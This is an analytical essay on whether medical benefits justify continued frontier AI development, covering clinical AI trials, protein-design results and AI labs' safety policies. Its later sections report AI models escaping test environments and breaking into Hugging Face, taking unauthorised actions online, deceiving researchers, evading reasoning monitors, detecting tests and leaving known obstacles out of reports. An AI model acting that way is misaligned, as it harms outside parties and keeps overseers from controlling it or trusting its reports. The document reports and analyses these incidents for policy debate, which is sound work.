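The study can't establish that AI was the cause. It didn't compare these centres with ones that never had AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed. The later patients were also a little younger and more often male. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination. Detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, didn't change.

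Other doctors disputed what the drop means. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as checking that they see the whole bowel wall. They think this is safe if hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. The policy is sensible, but patients examined on a day without AI still need a doctor who can find adenomas. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, as if they were waiting for the software to point something out.

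The Norwegian doctors didn't get measurably worse after they stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss of skill may be temporary, which would fit both results. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the software, perhaps because they paid it little attention, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in performance in examinations without AI, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". However, the study lasted three years, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss.

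If the Polish result is right, it also casts doubt on the trials that favour AI. In reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori noted that doctors in a trial's comparison group may do worse than usual because they have become used to AI, which would make the software look better than it is. They described their own study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive answer.

There is little sign that the same thing happened in the Swedish breast trial, although it could have, since each radiologist read for both groups. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, gives the detection rate without AI as 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,033 women. The final figure of 5.0 implies a rate of about 4.5 among the later women, and chance could easily explain that drop.

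### Patients unlike those in the training data

An AI program learns what disease looks like from the images its developers collected, so it may do worse on types of patients who rarely appear in them. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that the colonoscopy software they tested has this problem with inflammatory bowel disease, which about one in eight of the Norwegian patients had. The disease changes the look of the bowel lining, and early cancer in these patients may not resemble the growths the software learned to recognise.

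Differences between hospitals can also cause problems. Google's mammography program did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. It caught 54% of the cancers that were found over 39 months, compared with 44% for the first radiologist to read each image, though it raised slightly more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports no systematic differences between demographic groups. But when the researchers ran the program at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new images differed enough that the researchers had to reset the score at which it flagged a mammogram.

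A wrong setting could do harm without anyone noticing. For example, a program might be set to send the riskiest 10% of mammograms to a second radiologist. If a new machine produced images that the program scored lower, it might send only 5%, and some women with cancer would miss a second reading that could have saved them. A milder shortfall occurred in Sweden, where the developer had set Transpara to give about 10% of examinations the top score, but only 7.2% received it.

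Checking whether AI is unfair to a group requires recording who belongs to it. The Swedish researchers didn't record ethnicity, because clinics there don't routinely collect it, although up to 35% of the population they invited had an immigrant background. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether AI worked equally well for women of all ethnicities.

### Language models and diagnosis

A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and which of many possible diseases fits. Large language models can attempt all of this, and they do very well on written cases. But whoever writes a case has already picked out the facts that matter. A real patient may forget to mention a symptom or describe it misleadingly.

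In a 2025 experiment led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, 1,298 people in Britain imagined themselves in a medical situation described to them, then said what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Given the full descriptions, language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some left out important details, and others didn't recognise the right answer when the model gave it. Since the participants weren't ill, real patients might do better or worse.

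Trained clinicians seem to benefit more from the technology. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked clinicians' notes during appointments and warned them of possible mistakes. They compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, 39,849 in total. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

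This study is much closer to ordinary practice than a written test, because the patients were real and the clinicians could ignore the advice. But OpenAI helped evaluate its own product, and the reviewers judged the clinicians' notes, which the tool also encouraged clinicians to write more fully. Patients of clinicians with the tool weren't significantly more likely to report feeling better. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models may help more, but better scores on written cases wouldn't be enough to show that.

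## Whether medical progress needs the most capable general models

Most of the AI with good evidence in patients is narrow, like the mammogram program in the Swedish trial, although the Kenyan clinics used a general-purpose model, GPT-4o. The benefits patients already get therefore mostly don't depend on the continued development of frontier models, though people who say the risks can be managed usually assume that medical benefits do. The far larger benefits that Amodei predicts depend on it almost by definition, because he expects them from general systems much better than today's. So the cancers found in Sweden aren't an argument against a halt, but campaigners for one can't promise that medicine would lose nothing.

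### What campaigners say about medical AI

PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that it would ban only general-purpose models more powerful than today's, leaving almost all existing AI and most future models legal. The Future of Life Institute similarly described its 2023 letter as a request to the "very small pool of actors" able to train such systems. Neither group wrote an exemption for medicine. An AI system that reads mammograms would fall outside both proposals because it is small and specialised, but an enormous model trained for medical research could be covered.

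MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) gives a careful account of how a separate medical AI might work, although MIRI doesn't want anyone to build one. MIRI guesses that some subjects, including programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory (the mathematics of conflict and cooperation), make an AI system dangerous sooner than others. Large language models learn about all of these because they train on text about nearly everything.

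MIRI imagines a weak AI that reads medical papers and rewrites only the medical facts in a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a new model on those facts alone, so that it learned as little as possible about computers or people. They would stop at the first sign of danger, whereas MIRI says companies now keep patching until the sign disappears. MIRI thinks such a project might find cures for cancer and many disorders of ageing before it had to stop.

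MIRI doesn't think a model's medical abilities could be kept separate from general ones for long. It argues that some medical problems require general intelligence, so a model that kept improving at medicine would eventually work out things nobody had taught it. MIRI says it would trust no more than about ten people to run such a project, and it would prefer that nobody try.

This is a better argument than saying that medical AI is narrow, because it explains why the subject matter affects the danger and includes the limits of that explanation. But nobody has built such a model, and the prediction that it would produce cancer cures is a guess. Removing people from the medical literature would also remove information that scientists need to judge a surprising result, such as who ran the trial, how many patients dropped out and whether another laboratory got the same answer.

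### How large the narrow systems are

AlphaFold is the usual example of narrow AI that changed a science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out. It also compares related proteins from different species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

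When AlphaFold 2 came out in 2020, the biologist Andrei Lupas predicted that it would change medicine, research and "everything". The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, which quotes him on its blog, says it has most directly affected structural biology. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that does one task, predicting protein structures, very well.

Most narrow systems take far less computing power to train than general ones:

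| System | Main training material | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Breast X-rays | Unpublished, probably under 10<sup>21</sup> |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures and sequences | About 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Evo 2 | DNA | About 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | Unpublished, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by outside estimates |

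The figure for mammogram-reading programs is a rough estimate. Suppose a program needs three trillion operations to learn from an image. Going through two million images 100 times would then take 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a network with 40 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about six operations per weight for each letter.

A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed every other system in the table, as well as the experiment that Londoño gave as an example of what a pause would stop. In that experiment, Stanford researchers designed bacteria-killing viruses with Evo models, which learn from DNA and can't draft a letter or operate a computer.

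Narrow and general AI share chips and methods. ESM3 learned by filling in hidden parts of proteins, much as a language model learns by predicting words. A limit on training runs wouldn't interfere with narrow models' use of these shared chips and methods, but the tougher measures campaigners propose to enforce a halt might. Recursion's chief executive told ZDNET in 2023 that the company was already training biology models with billions of parameters, or weights. Its supercomputer has 504 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than the 16 that MIRI's proposed agreement would allow outside a monitored facility. A ban on research into better algorithms could hinder medicine more, since many of the methods used in protein models came from language models.

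### What general models add

General models can attempt research tasks that a protein-structure program can't do, such as deciding which protein to study, finding out what other laboratories have tried and writing the code to analyse an experiment. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible" but that his company wants AI that works with scientists throughout the research process. Stanford's Biomni, which Anthropic describes as a general-purpose biomedical agent, lets Claude use hundreds of databases and programs that a biologist would otherwise have to choose between and learn.

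General and specialist models often work together. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests protein designs, describes a process in which a general model plans the project, specialist models predict and design the proteins, and an automated laboratory measures the results. The company would profit from more laboratory testing, but Anthropic divided the work the same way when it had Claude design binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target.

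According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, 26.7% of the protein binders designed with Claude Mythos Preview worked, as did 22.6% of those designed with Claude Opus 4.8, when each model handled all 15 targets in one session. The rate rose to 35.1% when Claude handled the targets separately. A typical project achieves 10% to 15%. Claude also beat most of the human entries in design contests for some of the same targets, although in four of the six contests it had access to those entries and was only instructed not to use them.

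Changing how scientists ran the task raised the success rate by at least eight percentage points, about twice the gap between the two models. So scientists could probably get better results from existing models during a halt. The results also suggest that general models help when used with specialist tools, though a protein that sticks to its target still needs much more development to become a drug.

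Claims about speed also need checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude analysed a chemical sample and wrote its report within 25 minutes, whereas the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement. But a chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour for the same analysis. Most of the four days must have gone on waiting or other work, which a better model wouldn't necessarily shorten.

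The best argument against separating medical AI from the most capable general models is that the same abilities make general models both useful and dangerous. A system that can plan for hours, write its own software and get around obstacles could take over much of a scientist's work, but it could also break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did. If medicine needs those abilities, training the model on medical data would not be enough to remove the danger.

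Anthropic's purchases of small biotech firms are weaker evidence for this argument. They show that the company expects to make money from biology. They also suggest that it needs laboratories, data and experienced biologists, which a halt on training would not affect.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) appeared to show that a general model could make a discovery with little help. It reported that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA, and asked it to find more in databases of genes from the ocean, soil and other habitats.

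About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes of this type and selected 20 for closer study, work that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months. One agent found a row of short, repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR.

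Nobody yet knows what the new system does, and other scientists hadn't reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise other key parts of the system, including the repeats and the extra protein.

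Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had found those parts more than a year earlier. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a biotech company he advised filed a patent application covering them in 2023. His group hadn't published its findings, but it had shared drafts and other details with Claude while using it for writing and code. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic answered that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication.

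Mestre almost certainly found these systems first. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had been discussing them with Mestre for years. It is harder to tell whether Claude found them independently. Mestre was struck that Claude had turned to the same 2022 experiment as his group, but he accepts that this could be a coincidence. Anthropic hasn't published the exact prompts. It could release them, then repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre's group shared its findings. If that model also found the system, that would remove most of the doubt. A failure would prove little, because an older model might be less capable.

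Even if Claude worked independently, the discovery didn't require Claude, since Mestre found the enzymes before Anthropic had released it. The model's advantage was speed, but any patient who benefits will probably still wait a long time. Scientists first reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. A halt on training better models would also let biologists keep using the one that did the search, since it already exists.

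### Choosing which molecule to make

In *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, OpenAI introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from published drug research, and uses it to test whether better general models are also better at a chemist's work. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%. The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is decent evidence that progress in the most capable general models helps with chemistry.

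The total combines very different scores on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% for reconstructing molecules from drawings and chemical groups, but only about half the credit for choosing compounds and predicting their properties. In one problem, models had to predict how three related compounds would behave. One compound blocked a cancer-related protein at a lower dose, while another entered cells more easily and lasted longer in contact with liver enzymes. Chemists routinely make such trade-offs, and a wrong choice can waste weeks of laboratory work.

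The benchmark has four parts, and the fourth tests how well a model explains the evidence. If all four counted equally, Astra's marks on the other three would limit its total to about 74%, even with perfect explanations. The total of 83.3% must therefore give extra weight to the parts where Astra scored higher. Chemists saw a similar pattern in 2024. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports that language models beat human chemists in every topic but couldn't reliably apply chemical reasoning or judge their own performance.

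OpenAI admits that its models may have seen the published research during training, and that the results don't show whether they can discover drugs. The conditions were harder than real work in one way, because each model had a single attempt without tools or new experiments. An Astra model with a good specialist program for predicting properties might choose much better. That would support combining the two kinds of AI, which chemists can do without a stronger general model.

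### Hard cases for a limit on computing power

A limit on the computing power used for training would be the simplest way to stop frontier training without restricting medical AI. It would not affect systems that read mammograms, but some other systems are harder to classify.

A very large biology-only model might exceed the limit even though it is no good at general tasks. Training ESM3 took 7% more operations than MIRI's proposed maximum of 10<sup>24</sup>, and training Evo 2 took more than twice that maximum. Evo 2's developers could have complied by training the same network on less than half as much DNA, probably with some loss of accuracy. The agreement's exemption for safe, specialised AI might cover such models, but officials would have to inspect the training data. Otherwise a company could add medical papers to a general model's training data and call it a biology project.

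Officials might also decide that biology models need stricter limits, since some could help people make weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Computing power alone is a poor way to compare the danger of models trained on different kinds of data, such as DNA and internet content.

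A halt would also need a rule for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a field such as medicine. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Suppose a company used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a general model before a halt began, and a hospital now wants to use 10<sup>22</sup> more to adapt it to kidney disease. A rule that counted the total would forbid the adaptation, although it would add only 0.02%. A rule that counted each new run separately would allow it, but would also let a company improve a general model in hundreds of small steps. Counting all the training added to a model since the halt began would deal with both problems, if inspectors could trace every copy.

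A model fine-tuned for medicine also usually keeps its other skills, so it should count as general. The fine-tuning may improve its medical performance only slightly. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, scored 27.5% on MedChemBench in June, and the general GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%. The June scores may not be comparable with later scores, because OpenAI could have changed the problems or the marking. But if specialising a model adds only a couple of points, specialisation can't replace much of what a stronger general model might offer.

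The remaining case is a halt like the one the 2023 letter proposed, in which existing frontier models stay in use but nobody trains a stronger one. Clinics could keep using software that checks doctors' notes, and biologists could keep using Claude to go through gene databases. The models' knowledge would slowly go out of date, but they could still look up new papers.

This arrangement would preserve the most medical benefit, but it would also preserve the dangers of existing models. Their capabilities would also keep improving as scientists connected them to better tools and ran more copies at once. In the protein work, a change of method produced an improvement from 26.7% to 35.1%. A limit on training wouldn't prevent such gains, which is good for medicine but less reassuring for anyone worried about loss of control.

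### What a halt would keep, delay or lose

The effect on medicine depends heavily on which halt governments choose:

| Benefit | Halt only on models stronger than today's | MIRI's proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI for mammograms and colonoscopies | Kept | Kept |
| AlphaFold's protein structures | Kept | Kept |
| Larger models trained only on biology | Kept | Delayed or lost unless officials exempt them |
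| Research help from existing general models | Kept | Kept if inspectors can tell use from training |
| Research help from stronger general models | Delayed until the halt ends | Delayed, perhaps for decades |
| Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology | Delayed, or lost under a permanent ban | Delayed, perhaps for decades |

Human drug trials already under way could continue under either plan. Some medical work might go faster if engineers and chips moved from frontier training to medical tools, as campaigners hope, but investors in general models might not want to fund protein research.

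The largest medical loss from a pause could be a delay in developing a general model that predicts which drugs will fail in people, which existing models can't do reliably. This loss is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on why prediction is difficult. If the main obstacle is that scientists have too little data on how human bodies respond to drugs, a smarter model wouldn't help much until laboratories and trials supplied the data, and a pause of a few years would do little harm to medicine. If the data are already good enough and researchers are missing the patterns in them, stronger models could make a large difference soon, and the same pause would do serious harm.

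## Whether the risks are being managed

The case against a halt assumes that medicine needs stronger general models and that developers can keep the risks acceptably low while building them. The leading companies now measure several dangers and have set written limits. Their rules are weaker on what must happen when a model reaches a limit, and outsiders can check only part of what the companies do.

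"Managed" is too vague to test, so here it means that four things are true:

1. Somebody has identified the danger and can measure it.
2. Somebody has set a limit in advance.
3. Somebody has to act when the danger reaches the limit, even if acting is expensive.
4. An outsider can check that all of this happens.

Many countries' controls on lead in drinking water pass all four tests. Laboratories can measure the lead, the law sets a maximum, the water company has to act above that level, and an inspector can take a separate sample. A company that failed one of the tests might still supply clean water, but its customers would have to trust that it did. Similarly, an AI company that fails a test won't necessarily cause a disaster.

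### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company matched each level of capability with a set of protections, and promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level.

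Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. That may well be true, but Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet, so it gave up the promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it.

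In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite defends nearly all of it and thinks some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an early draft and was more worried. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as telling TIME that Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities.

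The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or one that doubles the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

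If Anthropic and a less careful rival were each a month away from finishing a highly capable model, neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and the rival would have no convincing safeguards. This is the kind of race campaigners fear most, and it is quite likely when the leading American companies are only a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and it might, but nobody could hold it to that.

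It is also hard to tell when a model has become highly capable. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year. Progress would count as doubled if one year brought two years' worth of gains, making training about 81 times as effective. In July Anthropic clarified that progress has to speed up overall. If a chip shortage halved the pace and AI systems doing research doubled it again, this part of the definition wouldn't be met, even though AI was making an enormous difference. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives no sign of runaway acceleration. That is fair, but requiring an overall speed-up makes the threshold a poor early warning. In February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than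 it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether a risk is acceptable. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models pose risks anyway. Outside experts have to review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks them to. These reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, which makes the review worth having. But the executives may approve the report before the review is finished. A separate annual audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether the risks were low.

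### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises to sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new attack on such a target when given only a general goal. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules call for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

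This is a limit set in advance with an instruction to stop, and it affected how OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities. It paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it began releasing the model.

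Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI's rules require it to stop only until it has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI judges whether those safeguards are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations, consists of the company's own leaders. OpenAI can also relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without them.

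OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. About one request in twelve still got through. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, somebody who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can block suspicious accounts, so the true figure could be much lower. OpenAI also limited Astra's most powerful hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its filters might interrupt legitimate work.

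Eight weeks after Astra received the rating, OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to paying ChatGPT users. It costs $1 per million input tokens (short chunks of text), and OpenAI suggests using it to copy invoices into accounting software. The company's rules allow the release because Terra has the protections built for Astra. "Critical" describes what a model could do without safeguards, so the remaining risk depends on how well the safeguards work. Most of the published evidence about that comes from OpenAI.

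Some of that evidence is unflattering, which makes it more believable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi goes through the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning for signs of trouble. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Zvi takes this to mean OpenAI is losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra may behave just as well outside the tests, but its good scores are weaker evidence of that than GPT-6 Astra's were.

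### What went wrong in 2026

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running without their usual guardrails because the company meant to keep them isolated. They reached the internet through a software flaw. OpenAI says the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, investigated too, and all three organisations published reports in August.

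OpenAI then cut many of the links through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI had AI agents look for weaknesses, they found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost every one of these services.

In September a research model escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models on 20 September, then resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, with internet access blocked. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but other reports date it to 20 September, so it is unclear whether OpenAI paused at once or after 18 days. The company announced the restart on 23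 October, three weeks after it happened. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Other companies had similar accidents. At Anthropic, models without their normal cyber safeguards reached the internet from a badly configured test environment run by another company. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that allowed it internet access. Better isolation would not have prevented this, because the model misused access that the testers had given it.

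Companies delayed or cancelled several pieces of work:

| Company | What it held back | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training, in August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Some training and testing | Its own cyber incidents | Had mostly resumed by 1 September |
| Meta | Release of Muse models | Safety and security concerns | Not stated |
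| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its best models, in September | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model overstepped its instructions | Cancelled |

The cancellation was probably the most expensive of these decisions. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, Gangwar (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives OpenAI's milder account, that the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation or how it described its work to users.

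Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. In OpenAI's own tests, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It may still be much better than the cancelled model, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published results. OpenAI also had not announced in advance how honest a model must be to be released.

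### Caught in time, or repaired too late

The companies can fairly claim that they found their failures and acted on them. They stopped valuable work, told the organisations affected and let outsiders look for more faults. OpenAI also says its search found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Pilots and surgeons also learn from near misses, and an industry that reports many near misses may be safer than one that reports none.

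But the repairs came only after control had failed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Another model escaped after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. In October, METR and Redwood announced that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The repairs also mostly make escape harder rather than removing whatever leads a model to attempt it. When OpenAI tested whether models would break into decoy systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time, while Astra stayed within its task. That suggests progress on the underlying behaviour, unless Astra recognised the decoys.

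Both accounts fit the record, so the choice between them depends on how severe the harm could be. Finding and fixing faults afterwards is a reasonable way to manage risk if the worst outcome is a break-in that engineers can repair. It wouldn't work for a loss of control that people couldn't reverse.

Senior people at the companies don't claim to have solved that problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both.

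### Whether market incentives are enough

Huang and Zuckerberg think customers and the threat of lawsuits will make companies careful. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports this view. Businesses don't want an agent that opens programs without permission and gives a misleading account of what it did, so cancelling it made sense for both safety and sales. Mint reports that Zuckerberg described Meta's delay as part of its "day-to-day work".

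The break-ins are a harder case because Hugging Face was harmed by a test of models it hadn't chosen to use. A customer can switch suppliers, but an outsider can only sue, and has to know whom to sue. Some of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI contacted may not have known about the activity until the company told them. The incidents didn't deter investors either, as OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

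Competition has also weakened a safety rule directly, since Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason for dropping its pledge. A company can gain business by being more reliable than its competitors and still lose business if it pauses development while they continue. So market incentives probably help with faults that customers notice, but the events of 2026 give little reason to rely on them to prevent rare disasters.

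Elon Musk has suggested that the leading companies let competitors test their models before release. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them, but they would also have an incentive to exaggerate what they found. Like the review that Hassabis proposes, their tests would miss accidents that happen during development.

### What the law requires

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei names three American state laws he supported that make developers more open about their safety work: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He says lawmakers couldn't write good detailed rules while the dangers were still unclear, so it made sense to start by having companies disclose their procedures, tests and serious incidents. He thinks disclosure is no longer enough.

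California's law, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. That turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but each company writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of OpenAI's valuation in November.

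The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly. If a model gets out of control without injuring anyone, the developer generally has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get round controls, in a way that points to a greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't explain how companies behaved in 2026.

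The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These rules come much closer to passing the tests for a duty to act and an outside check, although the Commission has hardly had time to use its powers. The rules apply to models on the European market, so they may not reach a model that escapes from an American laboratory before release.

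Companies have also influenced these rules. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, acknowledged in September that the company had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, and said he would prefer to have one.

### The comparison with medicine

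A drug company has to prove to a regulator that a drug is safe enough and works before selling it, and the FDA can stop a trial at any time. In many large trials, a committee independent of the company reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early, often under rules written beforehand. Drug development therefore passes all four tests reasonably well, though dangerous drugs sometimes reach the market.

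Narrow medical AI already faces similar rules. A company that wants to sell a program for reading mammograms in the United States needs FDA clearance, but OpenAI could release Astra there without comparable approval.

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei extended this proposal in November to cover training and internal use. He also wants drug regulators to accept more AI predictions in place of slow experiments, to speed up the approval of medicines that AI helps create.

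The comparison with drug regulation is strongest on the burden of proof. A drug company has a strong interest in believing its product is safe, so regulators make the final decision. AI companies have the same interest. Drug trials also start with a few people, much as OpenAI first gave Astra's strongest hacking functions to a few testers.

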